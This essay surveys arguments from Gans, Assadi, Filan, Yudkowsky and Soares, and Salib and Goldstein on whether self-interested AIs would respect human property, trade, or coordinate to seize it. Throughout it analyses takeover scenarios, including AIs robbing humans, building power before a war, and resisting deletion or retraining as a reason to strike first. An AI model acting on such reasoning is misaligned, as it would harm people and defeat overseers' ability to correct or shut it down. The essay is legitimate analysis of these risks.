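An AI that needed nothing from humans might harm them by accident, for example by polluting the air. Thompson suggests that humans could pay it to stop. If pollution saved the AI 5 and cost humans 20, both sides would gain from any payment between 5 and 20. He argues that larger harms would give humans more reason to find a way to pay, as long as the two sides could define and enforce the terms at a low enough cost.

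To bribe the AI to pollute less, humans need something that it wants and can't take. Land or chips would not qualify if the AI were strong enough to seize them. Even if humans had something suitable, a single payment would not bind the AI in later years, and a successful bribe would give it a reason to threaten more pollution. Bribery is most promising where humans can still enforce an agreement, and there they may also be able to punish the pollution.

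### An AI that can't control its own agents

An AI might also hold back from seizing property because it would need help that it couldn't trust. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) begins with a "jungle" economy in which the strong can take everything from the weak. An AI there that is stronger than every human, and can always use more resources, ends up with everything.

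Gans then assumes that the AI must use resources to become stronger. Imagine a hundred people ranked from weakest to strongest, each owning one unit of resources. If becoming strong enough to rob the next person takes 0.02 units for the first, 0.04 for the second and so on, the fiftieth takes a full unit, so the AI stops there and the stronger half keep their property. If each step took a quarter as much, robbing even the strongest person would take only half a unit, and the AI would rob everyone. Since the AI starts with nothing, it must also be able to get its first resources using almost none.

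In his main argument, Gans drops the earlier assumption that the AI can make itself stronger and assumes it can improve only by creating specialised AIs with goals of their own. To gain power, a paperclip-making AI would have to switch on another AI whose goal was power. That AI would soon become stronger than the paperclip maker and take its resources as well. The paperclip maker would foresee this and leave the other AI switched off. It would still create research AIs, because they couldn't take its resources. Gans concludes that the paperclip maker would get everything it used through voluntary trade.

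If this argument is right, land would be protected even if its owners produced nothing, which neither taxation nor payment in advance can achieve. Thompson chose to study a harder case, in which the AI is strong enough to control its helpers. Gans also claims that an AI that only trades can't make humans worse off. That claim is too strong, because the farmhands in the wheat example lost their wages even though nothing was stolen.

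Gans doubts that the AI could create a helper whose goal was to collect resources for it and then stop, because the helper could never be certain that its job was finished and would have a reason to keep gathering power and avoid being switched off. He acknowledges that his result fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals. A LessWrong post on his work, *AI and the paperclip problem*, suggests that the AI could copy the code that describes its goal. One commenter replies that the goal may not exist as a separate piece of code that another system could use.

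Copying the whole AI would avoid that problem. Whether the original could trust the copy would depend on what the AI wanted. The two would share an aim if both wanted the world to contain more paperclips, but they would be rivals if each wanted to be rich itself.

The LessWrong post also argues that an AI might take the risk because the prize is so large. Suppose it could make 1,000 paperclips through honest trade, a billion with a loyal power-seeking helper and none with a disloyal one. If every paperclip mattered equally to it, it would create the helper as long as the chance of loyalty was above one in a million. If its satisfaction grew with the square root of the number of paperclips, the chance would have to be above one in a thousand. Gans's argument therefore applies only to AIs that are very unsure of their helpers or easily satisfied.

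In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a column for the policy site VoxEU, Gans says the greater risk may be "an old-fashioned one", in which a human deliberately creates an AI whose goal is to acquire power.

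## Whether AIs would protect human property to protect their own

The paperclip-making AI in Gans's argument never switches on a power-seeking AI, because the power-seeking AI would rob it. If there were many AIs, stronger ones would already be running, and every AI with property would have to consider who might rob it later. Some writers think this worry would protect human property even if humans produced nothing, because an AI that helped rob humans would make it more normal for the strong to rob the weak.

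### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, who blogs as guive, makes this argument at greatest length. He works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska. Leaving out federal property, Alaska's wealth is roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for every American outside the state. The 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks the main obstacle is that the seizure would destroy trust in property, though many Americans also care about Alaskans. Everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expected to lose what they built would build less. He cites the collapse of Russian output under War Communism as an example.

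The sums make this plausible. An American with $300,000 would lose on balance by taking the $3,000 if doing so raised their chance of later losing everything by more than about one percentage point.

Robin Hanson made a similar argument in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but blond people might be next, and nobody knows where it would end. Organising the first attack is hard, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. A first attack also makes the next one easier to organise, so everyone else has a reason to oppose the first. Victims with many ties to the rest of society are harder to attack, because they hear about the plan early and can retaliate or suggest a different victim.

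### Property as a focal point

Assadi calls secure property a focal point, like the limits that enemies sometimes observe in war. Drivers likewise keep to one side of the road because they expect others to, whether or not they like each other.

Suppose an AI gains 10 units by joining a successful raid on human property and loses 50 by joining a raid that fails because most other AIs defend the owners. If it stays out, it gains and loses nothing. It should join only if it thinks the raid has at least an 83 per cent chance of attracting a majority. None of the AIs joins as long as each expects the others to defend property, but they all would if each expected the others to join.

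*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* similarly describes law as a promise by a very large group to help the weaker side in any smaller fight. An AI that wanted to break the promise would have to recruit a majority, and any AI it approached could report it. Neither this difficulty nor the fear of being robbed next depends on human nature. But compassion also protects weak people today, and self-interested AIs wouldn't have any. The essay therefore looks at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. It tentatively concludes that societies often treat these people terribly, but usually much better than they would without law.

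Assadi also denies that property rights come from instinct. Hunter-gatherers usually expect a successful hunter to share the meat, and they may ridicule, shun or even murder one who refuses. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls this "socially enforced altruism". Assadi concludes that large societies have strong property rights because these help people coordinate, which would be just as useful to AIs. But the same example shows that a group can coordinate on a rule that takes from some of its members, so AIs could need a property rule without needing it to cover humans.

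### How much extra risk would deter an AI

Fear of being robbed next deters an AI from robbing humans only if doing so makes the AI more likely to lose its own property. Suppose a hundred AIs own 90 units of wealth each and humans together own 1,000. If the AIs took all the humans' wealth and split it equally, each AI would have 100 units. Suppose also that each AI already has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything to other AIs later, so without the seizure it expects to keep 81 units on average. The table leaves out what the AIs would lose in the fight.

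| Rise in an AI's chance of later losing everything | Wealth it expects to keep after the seizure | Gain or loss from the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | +9 |
| 1 percentage point | 89 | +8 |
| 9 percentage points | 81 | 0 |
| 20 percentage points | 70 | −11 |

More generally, let *h* now be humans' share of all wealth, *q* the chance that an AI loses everything later if nobody robs humans, and Δ the amount by which the seizure raises that chance. If the AIs divide the proceeds in proportion to what they already own, each gains when

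Δ < *h* · (1 − *q*).

Deterring the AIs takes a rise of 9 percentage points when humans own 10 per cent of all wealth, as in the table, but only 0.9 points when humans own 1 per cent. Economic growth doesn't change these figures, because the AIs' property grows along with the property they could steal. If Δ is zero, though, the AIs gain however little humans own, unless the seizure makes them lose something else.

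Lost investment is one such cost. In the example, the seizure makes each AI about 11 per cent richer. If it also frightened AIs into investing less, and that cut the value of everything they owned by a tenth, they would gain nothing, even if the risk did not increase.

If an AI's satisfaction grew with the square root of its wealth, making it cautious about risk, a rise of about 4.6 points would deter it instead of 9. But an AI might not expect anyone to rob it for many years. If the danger were 20 years away, the interest rate was 5 per cent and the AI spent its income every year, it would take a rise of about 26 points to deter it. The argument is therefore strongest for cautious AIs that expect to become vulnerable soon.

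### AIs that become obsolete

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan gives a reason to think that Δ would be close to zero. Property rights are useful because people who do useful work need them. If humans did no useful work, AIs could take humans' property without touching that of any productive AI, so an AI that still worked would have no reason to think its own property would be taken next.

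Assadi replies that productive AIs won't stay productive. He imagines A AIs that are somewhat better than humans, B AIs that are better than A, and C AIs that are the best. One day the A AIs will have nothing useful to contribute but will still own what they have saved, as humans do now. A rule that allows AIs to rob those who can't contribute is therefore bad for anyone who expects to end up in that position.

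Matthew Barnett had already argued that AIs would "get old" as better ones replaced them, and so would not want to make it normal to rob the old. He also thought they would inherit human legal traditions and would value the rule of law because it lets them make long-term plans.

Filan finds it plausible that AIs will keep becoming obsolete, but points out that progress might end once AIs make the best possible use of every atom. Assadi suggests that even then, fashions and ways of organising companies might keep changing, so different AIs would be best at different times. He adds that some AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, though his argument doesn't rely on this.

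An AI might also avoid obsolescence by upgrading itself. Assadi asks why humans couldn't do the same, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to upgrade because engineers can design them to be upgraded, whereas brains didn't evolve for that. If AIs can upgrade themselves indefinitely and humans can't, Assadi has much less reason to expect AIs to become useless. An AI that could leave its property to a newer system with the same goals would also have little to fear from becoming obsolete.

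A further difficulty is that humans may soon live alongside AIs much more capable than themselves, yet few people have stopped eating pork to set those AIs a good example. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know from the start that better AIs will follow them. He adds that pigs don't respect any rule against killing, so killing one doesn't break a rule that both sides were keeping. But many people who work on AI risk have thought about the example humans set, and Filan believes most of them still eat meat. This is weak evidence, since a pig farm probably has no effect on how a future AI will treat humans. It does show that expecting stronger successors isn't enough by itself to make a group respect those weaker than itself.

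### Whether weaker AIs would strike

The most capable AIs might never expect to become obsolete. Filan imagines that they do 60 per cent of all work, while weaker AIs do the rest. Assadi thinks that if the strongest AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Suppose the strongest AIs pay the weaker ones 4,000 units a year and could collect 500 a year in rent from seized human land. If the seizure raised the weaker AIs' wages by an eighth, the extra 500 in wages would cancel out the rent.

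Filan suggests that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones as well and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replies that weaker AIs that expected this might blow up their own data centres, and that computers are much easier to destroy than land. Filan expects owners to protect computers better as they become more valuable. Assadi points out that owners have so far become less careful, since early computers were kept in locked rooms and he has often dropped his own. He also argues that small models may always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive jobs. If so, the strongest AIs would have to rebuild the small models they had destroyed.

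For a strike to be a serious threat, the weaker AIs would also need to own property and have skills that nobody could quickly copy. AIs like the workers on the wheat island, who earned only their running costs, would have no savings to protect, and an employer could replace a striker with a copy of a more willing AI.

### One owner, or only the best coordinators

Even AIs that wanted secure property could switch to a rule that left humans out. Assadi considers three such rules, which would reserve property for a single superintelligence, for the AIs that coordinate best, or for AIs in general.

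A single superintelligence would have no other AI to worry about, but Assadi thinks one is unlikely to appear, because it would probably require the software-driven explosion discussed earlier. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether software progress accelerates or fizzles out depends on *r* (not the interest rate here), the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AIs did all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of efficiency would take about 71 per cent as long as the last with an *r* of 2, and twice as long with an *r* of 0.5.

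Estimates of *r* vary widely, with values below 1 for soybean yields and between 2.5 and 5 for semiconductors. Of Davidson's estimates for software, Assadi most trusts the lowest, which comes from a chess program. He thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has recently been above 1 in AI. But recent progress also relied on more chips and more data from outside, and a software explosion would be too fast for anyone to supply much more of either. He therefore lowers his estimate from 50 per cent to only 5 to 10 per cent for an explosion, using his own judgement rather than the model.

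Without an explosion, he expects AIs to spend years working inside the human economy because their abilities are so uneven. At the end of 2025, the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. AIs have improved much since then, but the argument requires only that some important gaps remain while AIs acquire property and come to depend on human law.

AIs that coordinated far better than humans might instead keep property rights for themselves. If they coordinated perfectly, they could act as a single owner. Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would make this possible, because rational parties can still hide information and break promises. AIs could show each other their code, but a neural network is hard to understand even from the inside. They could also build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement between its makers. But one maker might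 hide a back door in it, and a less skilled maker might not be able to inspect it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more confident that AIs will solve these problems. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can verify their honesty, or jointly build a successor that represents all their goals. Humans couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. AIs that could check each other's intentions would also have less need to judge each other by how they had treated humans.

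Assadi thinks humans would keep basic property rights even if AIs were much better at coordinating. He notes that Amazon uses legal and software systems that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, yet it doesn't seize his cart. He argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because ants can't understand an offer, whereas AIs could easily make humans understand one. Filan replies that humans might be to AIs what ants are to humans, unable to take part in some form of cooperation that nobody has yet thought of. Assadi grants that this is possible but expects that some AIs would be left out too, which would give them a reason to side with humans.

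The comparison with Amazon is weaker than it looks because Amazon doesn't control the courts and police that protect the ice cream seller. If the AIs that coordinate best also ran the courts, they would need another reason to respect small owners' property. Assadi adds that the seller and Amazon have always shared a property system, unlike the British settlers and the Tasmanians they dispossessed.

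### A line between AIs and humans

The remaining rule, property for AIs only, is the most serious threat to Assadi's argument, because an obsolete AI could still own property under it. Every AI that might become useless would have reason to worry if AIs robbed humans for being useless, but an old AI could feel as safe as a new one if the reason was that the owners were human. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* notes that an obvious boundary can make one seizure look like "a special case", with no similar seizure likely to follow.

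A clear line between humans and AIs also makes the seizure easier to organise. In the earlier example, an AI joined a raid only if it thought a majority was at least 83 per cent likely to join. Secret recruitment would rarely make it that confident. But if all AIs saw humans as the obvious victims, each could expect the others to join without any plotting.

Critics of Assadi's view point to racial slavery in the United States. From the 1700s to the mid-1800s, white Americans enslaved Black people while white people's own property was generally secure. Most white people could profit from slavery or tolerate it without fearing that they would be enslaved next, so Δ in the formula was close to zero for them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likewise expects that if humans didn't lose their wealth fast enough in other ways, AIs would eventually coordinate to take it while respecting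 each other's property. He thinks this has often happened to groups that had wealth but little power.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could rob humans without damaging its reputation among AIs, just as someone who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn doesn't conclude that the man is a thief. They also imagine a city where the law gives mice most of the property and the right to make all the important decisions. It is safe to predict that the humans there would take control, though nobody could predict exactly how. Two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without deciding that most of the Earth belonged to humans. *On Owning Galaxies* adds that humans wouldn't be parties to such an agreement.

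Assadi answers that most ways of dividing the world, even natural ones, don't lead to war. When they do, the war is rarely one of extermination, and irrational ideology is often to blame. He also sees no reason why the sides should be AIs and humans instead of mixed alliances or rival groups of AIs. In the world wars, for example, Germans fought the English, who were much like them, and both sides had allies from more distant cultures. But slavery lasted for generations without a war of extermination, because law and everyday violence were enough to exclude Black people from the protection given to white people's property.

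A better reply is that humans already belong to the property system that AIs would join, whereas the hen and the mice never understood property or agreed to respect it. The AIs would therefore have to expel existing members, and a weak AI might worry that stronger ones would take this as permission to rob anyone weak. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of that, and that it would raise its own risk of being robbed by 50 percentage points. On average, its risk rises by 10 points, just enough to deter it in the earlier example. If it puts the chance at 2 per cent, its risk rises by only 1 point, and it gains by joining the seizure.

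AIs would also differ in how much they had to fear, and the strongest might have almost nothing to fear. Lawyers don't band together to rob everyone else, even though they deal with each other more often than with any one client and share a jargon that outsiders don't understand. Unlike lawyers, though, the strongest AIs might win such a fight. The safety of human property would then depend on whether weaker AIs were powerful enough, and worried enough about their own property, to defend it.

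### Making the line harder to draw

A boundary is less reassuring when some of the people it protects are close to it. Assadi gives the example of Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor known for the lines that begin "First they came". Niemöller at first supported Hitler and didn't object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when, contrary to his expectations, it began to persecute Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

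*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* therefore recommends a wide variety of robots and human-robot combinations, so that it is hard to draw a line between humans and robots. It also favours trade and friendship between the two groups, and warns against giving them separate laws. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson similarly suggests that humans and robots should live intermingled and use the same institutions to keep the peace.

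Mixed ownership could also protect human property. If AIs held half the shares in human-run companies, seizing those companies would rob AIs too. But AIs might buy out the human shareholders or take only the human-owned shares, which public records would make easy to identify. Digital copies of human brains would be harder to classify as human or AI, though nobody has yet made one.

AIs could also stop respecting human property without any agreement to do so. In Filan's hypothetical example, each of 200 AIs has a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to seize some human property, which makes the chance that at least one tries 63 per cent. If it succeeds, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this "somewhat concerning" but thinks AIs might police one another to protect the system. Even in his hopeful scenario, wars and revolutions continue among societies of humans and AIs, and some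 people lose their property.

AIs would have property to protect only if humans let them own it. Assadi therefore wants AIs with lasting goals to have the right to earn wages and hold property. Salib and Goldstein's proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* relies on AIs wanting to buy human labour, whereas Assadi's is meant to work even if humans have no labour worth selling. He warns that denying AIs rights would itself draw a sharp line between them and humans, as slavery did in Haiti, where the new ruler ordered the killing of all the French in 1804. He roughly estimates the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

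## Whether legal rights for AIs would make trade pay better

Assadi wants AIs to own property so that they will fear losing it. Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that rights would also let AIs gain more from trade. If AIs could sign contracts, own property and sue, both they and humans might expect to earn more from years of trade with each other than from a war.

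Salib and Goldstein's argument, like Goldstein's account of war, is about AIs of moderate power, because rights would make little difference to AIs that humans could easily control or that could easily defeat humanity. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to spend a long time between these extremes.

### Why each side would attack without rights

The model has two players, humans and AIs, whose goals partly conflict. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutting AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. An AI attack includes anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Both sides attack with full force, because a half-measure would invite retaliation.

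| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true of humans. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had held back. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

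Only the order of the payoffs matters. This order follows from assuming that the winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that it is better to attack than to be attacked.

Salib and Goldstein think present law gives humans a reason to attack AIs. A company owns all of its AI's working time, so it would gain by replacing an AI that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The company would get all the benefit, but everyone would bear the risk that the old AI fought back. Fines wouldn't deter an AI that expected to be deleted, because it would have nothing left to lose.

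### Why a right not to be deleted may not be enough

The simplest remedy would be to forbid companies from deleting AIs but still let them make AIs work. In the model, this transfers some value from humans to AIs that obey, so an obedient AI gets *t* and humans get 5,000 − *t*.

The AI obeys if the transfer it receives, *t*, is more than the 1,000 it would get from a war. An unanswered attack is worth 5,000 to humans, so they prefer making the AI work to leaving it alone if 5,000 − *t* is more than 3,000. Any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 therefore keeps the peace. But if an unanswered attack were worth only 3,999, *t* would have to be above 1,000 and below 999, which is impossible.

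Even a transfer of the right size might not last. Everything it gives AIs comes from humans, so AIs would expect humans to take it back once they could. Kindness could also be dangerous in this model, because AIs would gain by attacking if humans stopped making them work and left them alone.

### How contracts change the best move

Trade doesn't have this problem, because both sides gain from it. Suppose a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, who offers 3 for them. If both keep the bargain, each ends up with 3. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets more than 3, and so does a seller who takes the money and keeps the goods. Neither trusts the other, so they don't trade, and each is left with 1. If a court awards damages, anyone who cheats ends up with 2 after legal costs, so both sides keep the bargain.

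A court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power, but it could not enforce a promise not to start a war, since the winner might destroy the court. The AI needs a right to contract so that it can rely on the other party's promise, a right to own property so that nobody can confiscate the computing power it receives, and a right to sue anyone who damages its computers or steals from it.

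One such bargain is worth only 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But the two sides can keep bargaining, whereas a war ends all trade. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein then replace the first table with this one.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs trade | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

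If AIs have legal rights, an AI that expects humans to trade does better by trading too, but one that expects humans to attack should still attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, so each side also needs a reason to expect the other to trade. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant rights while AIs are still weak. Humans could safely exploit such AIs, so giving up the gains from doing so would be convincing evidence that they meant to cooperate.

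Humans might still pass a law to confiscate what AIs had earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies and immigrants can't vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their contracts become worthless, because the country would lose their business.

### How much trade it would take

The figure of 1,667 bargains depends on two simplifications. The first is that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned, so an AI that attacked after 1,000 bargains would in effect lose the 3,000 it had made from them. If it could keep the 3,000, it would compare the 5,000 only with what it expected to earn from future trade.

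The second simplification is that a payoff in the distant future counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general just mean that more bargains were needed. That isn't always so. If *g* is the yearly gain from trade and *r* the interest rate, trading for ever is worth about *g* ÷ *r*, and it beats an attack only when

*g* ÷ *r* > 5,000.

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, one bargain a year for ever is worth 60 in total. For trade to be worth more than seizure, the AI would need 84 bargains a year, for a gain of about 250. An AI that could double its resources every year by investing them would need 1,667 bargains a year. Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of contracts, so there might be plenty of bargains, but each must still offer the AI something it values.

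For peace to last, trade must also have no foreseeable end. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an earlier episode of AXRP, Salib accepted that if both sides could foresee a date in the near future when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would expect war on that date. Each would then want to strike first, and the peace could collapse immediately. Filan asked whether humans should therefore avoid finding out how long their labour will be useful. Salib thought it was probably better to know, because people could use laws and technology to make trade last longer.

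### What humans would have to sell

Salib and Goldstein say their proposal needs human labour to remain valuable in the long run, and they hope comparative advantage will keep it valuable. In their example, an AI whose goal is to discover prime numbers, but which has too few chips, might pay people to look after its servers instead of using those chips to control robots.

Whether an AI would gain by hiring humans depends on which resources are scarce. Suppose a robot needs 10 chip-hours and 5 kilowatt-hours to do a job, while a human needs no chips but requires food and housing that take 30 kilowatt-hours to supply. If a chip-hour is worth 10 kilowatt-hours to the AI, the robot uses the equivalent of 105 kilowatt-hours, so the AI does better to hire the human. If chips become so plentiful that a chip-hour is worth only 1 kilowatt-hour, the robot uses the equivalent of 15, and the AI does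 better to use the robot.

Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would prefer to seize the world's power supply and leave people to starve. They also suggest that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors, which would make energy plentiful and leave chips as the scarce resource. But if chip production kept growing, land and energy, which humans also need, would eventually limit AIs again.

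If human labour were worth almost nothing, people would have only land and capital to offer. An AI with property rights could buy these lawfully. Salib and Goldstein agree that this might keep the peace, but only until the sales were complete.

If humans rented land to an AI, trade could continue, but the AI would have less reason to keep the peace than if it hired human workers, because land stays productive without its owner. Suppose the AI could earn 900 tonnes a year from the wheat farm and paid 800 in rent. It would gain 100 a year, worth 2,000 tonnes at an interest rate of 5 per cent. If it seized the farm at a cost of 1,000 tonnes and spent 100 a year on guards, its net gain would be worth 15,000 tonnes at the same rate. Renewing the lease a thousand times wouldn't change this, because each renewal costs another year's rent.

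Rights could still restrain such an AI by giving it something to lose. Courts could fine it, cancel its licences or forbid others to deal with it. In his conversation with Filan, Salib compares it to Jeff Bezos, who obeys many tiresome laws instead of emptying Amazon's accounts and fleeing to Russia, because access to Amazon's markets is worth more. But if AIs did nearly all the work, they would also be most of the customers and suppliers. Losing access to markets would then hurt an AI only if other AIs refused to deal with it, so the threat would depend on whether they cared that it had robbed a human.

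Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is more relevant to people who own property but don't work, because it gave participants a financial stake but no new trading partner. But its participants were voters in a conflict that harmed both sides, which is different from a stronger party deciding whether to take a weaker one's land.

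### Rights as a way to grow strong

An AI might keep its contracts only until it was strong enough to win a war, and it could use its earnings to become that strong. Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously but reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so the worst that rights could do is delay the war and make it harder for humans to win.

The strength of this reply depends on how likely war would be without rights. Suppose humans would win a war half the time now, but only 5 per cent of the time after the AI had grown rich. If war is certain without rights, granting them improves humans' chances as long as the risk of a later war is below about 53 per cent. If the chance of war without rights is only 40 per cent, the risk of a later war must be below about 21 per cent. The model assumes that war is nearly certain without rights, so it can't settle this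 question.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI couldn't improve its own abilities without human oversight, or buy weapons or political influence, and it would have to report how it used its computing power. It would also have no right to privacy, to self-improvement or to make copies freely. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if the violation had harmed nobody yet. Humans could also build an off switch that worked some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over. Losing those chips would probably hurt AIs much more than people.

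These measures would help most while humans could still enforce them. Salib and Goldstein argue that this period could be long, because an AI would need to be extremely powerful before it would lose almost nothing by going to war and gain almost nothing from trade. But an AI could still gain from a war with heavy losses if the prize were large enough. On the wheat island, where rent eventually far exceeded wages, an AI could spend 99 per cent of the land's value on the fight and still gain more than it lost in human labour.

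### Whether firms would build AIs that keep their wages

A company that spends billions on training an AI expects to own what the AI earns. Salib accepts that if Congress suddenly gave capable AIs full rights, companies might stop building them, move abroad, or build systems that don't pursue goals of their own. He suggests instead that an AI could owe its creator 15 or 20 per cent of its revenue until investors had received a hundred times what they put in. An AI might accept this in exchange for being created.

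Suppose an AI costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 billion a year. If it paid 15 per cent of its revenue to the company that created it, the company would recover its costs in a little over three years, but would take 333 years to reach the hundredfold limit unless revenue grew. The payments would also prevent some trade. An AI that could make a vaccine for $90 and sell it for $100 would lose money after paying $15 to its creator. Filan points out that a cap would at least end this problem once the debt was paid.

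Assadi thinks wages for AIs would give companies a better incentive than they have now. If an AI could keep its wages, a company would get its money back only by training an AI that wanted to repay it. Assadi expects only aligned AIs, those that share their makers' aims, to want this. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, take the AI's goals as given.

Filan objected that the fear of an AI revolt should already give companies a strong reason to align their systems, perhaps a stronger one. Assadi answered that a revolt would harm everyone, so each company would bear only part of the harm it risks causing. He gave the example of Virginia's legislature, which debated abolishing slavery after Nat Turner's rebellion in 1831. Someone in that debate compared owning slaves to running a tiger farm, which may profit the owner but endangers the neighbours.

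Suppose better training costs a company 10 and reduces the chance of a revolt by one percentage point. If a revolt would cost the world 100,000, the training is worth 1,000 to the world. A company that would bear a thousandth of the damage gains only 1, so it doesn't pay for the training. If the better-trained AI would also choose to send the company 30 from its wages, the company would pay for the training.

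This works only if willingness to repay is a good sign of concern for people in general. A company could profit just as much from an AI that was loyal to the company and indifferent to everyone else. A self-interested AI might also repay for years to protect its reputation. Salib's scheme would weaken the incentive further, because a company with a legally enforceable claim on an AI's revenue could collect even from an AI that didn't want to pay.

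Giving AIs rights would also take property from their present owners. Assadi says people could no longer own AIs, just as nobody may now own slaves, though they could still own land, chip factories and the companies that make AIs. He wouldn't extend rights to systems like those of early 2026, which he thought had no goals that lasted from one task to the next. Salib and Goldstein would grant rights as soon as AIs could use them to their own benefit.

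### The law in late 2026

Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Under the general rule in 2026, as Salib and Goldstein describe it, AI systems have no legal rights or duties, however capable they are. They are the property of whoever creates them, and the owner may copy, change or delete them. An AI can't enforce a contract, and its owner may keep anything it earns. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested giving some autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", but the European Union did not adopt the idea.

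Some American states have denied AIs legal personhood. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting it, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Salib says that AIs wouldn't necessarily have to count as persons under his proposal. But they would still need to own property and sue in their own names, and legislators in these states might regard that as personhood.

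An AI could get some of the benefits of these rights through a company. Nearly every legal system lets companies own property, make contracts and sue, and an AI could in practice decide how a company spent its money. But the company's human owners could replace the AI or close the business. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, also requires company directors to be human. Most importantly, the AI would still be somebody's property, with no legal protection against deletion, so it would keep one of its main reasons to attack first.

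## How humans could lose their property without open theft

An AI that could own property, or that controlled a company with property, could acquire much of what humans own without breaking any contract. It might only have to save more than people do. AIs bidding against people for land could also push rents so high that people who owned no land could not afford food. A human government might also seize private property for its own purposes and later lose control to the AIs that ran it. Each of these outcomes would change what an AI could gain by theft.

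### Saving more than people do

Suppose AIs own 1 unit of wealth, humans own 99, and both earn a 10 per cent return each year. The AIs reinvest all their earnings, but humans spend 70 per cent of theirs, so human wealth grows by only 3 per cent a year.

| Years | Human wealth | AI wealth | AIs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 35 | 279 | 28 | 9% |
| 70 | 784 | 790 | 50% |
| 105 | 2,206 | 22,194 | 91% |
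| 140 | 6,206 | 623,700 | 99% |

In this example, humans own and spend about 63 times as much after 140 years as they did at the start. Their share falls, but this hurts them only when they need something that AIs also want and nobody can make more of.

If AIs start with a share *a* of all wealth, and AI and human wealth grow at yearly rates *g*₁ and *g*₂, AIs own half after

*t* = ln[(1 − *a*) ÷ *a*] ÷ ln[(1 + *g*₁) ÷ (1 + *g*₂)]

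years. AIs that started with a hundredth as much, 0.01 per cent, would need 140 years instead of 70. Higher returns shorten the wait far more than a smaller start lengthens it. If investments doubled in value every year and humans still spent seven-tenths of their income, AIs would go from 1 per cent to half in about 11 years.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describe a similar process among humans. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. The economist Brian Albrecht agrees about the past in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* He notes that most studies find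 firms can't easily replace workers with capital, but he finds it plausible that AI will change this. Robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were.

Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no sudden losses. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If saving rates differed, the coefficient would keep rising. Nearly everything would eventually belong to people who started rich, saved the most, took the right amount of risk and bound their heirs to do the same. A family that spent its fortune could almost never recover, because nobody could earn a new one by working.

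### Whether humans would remain the owners

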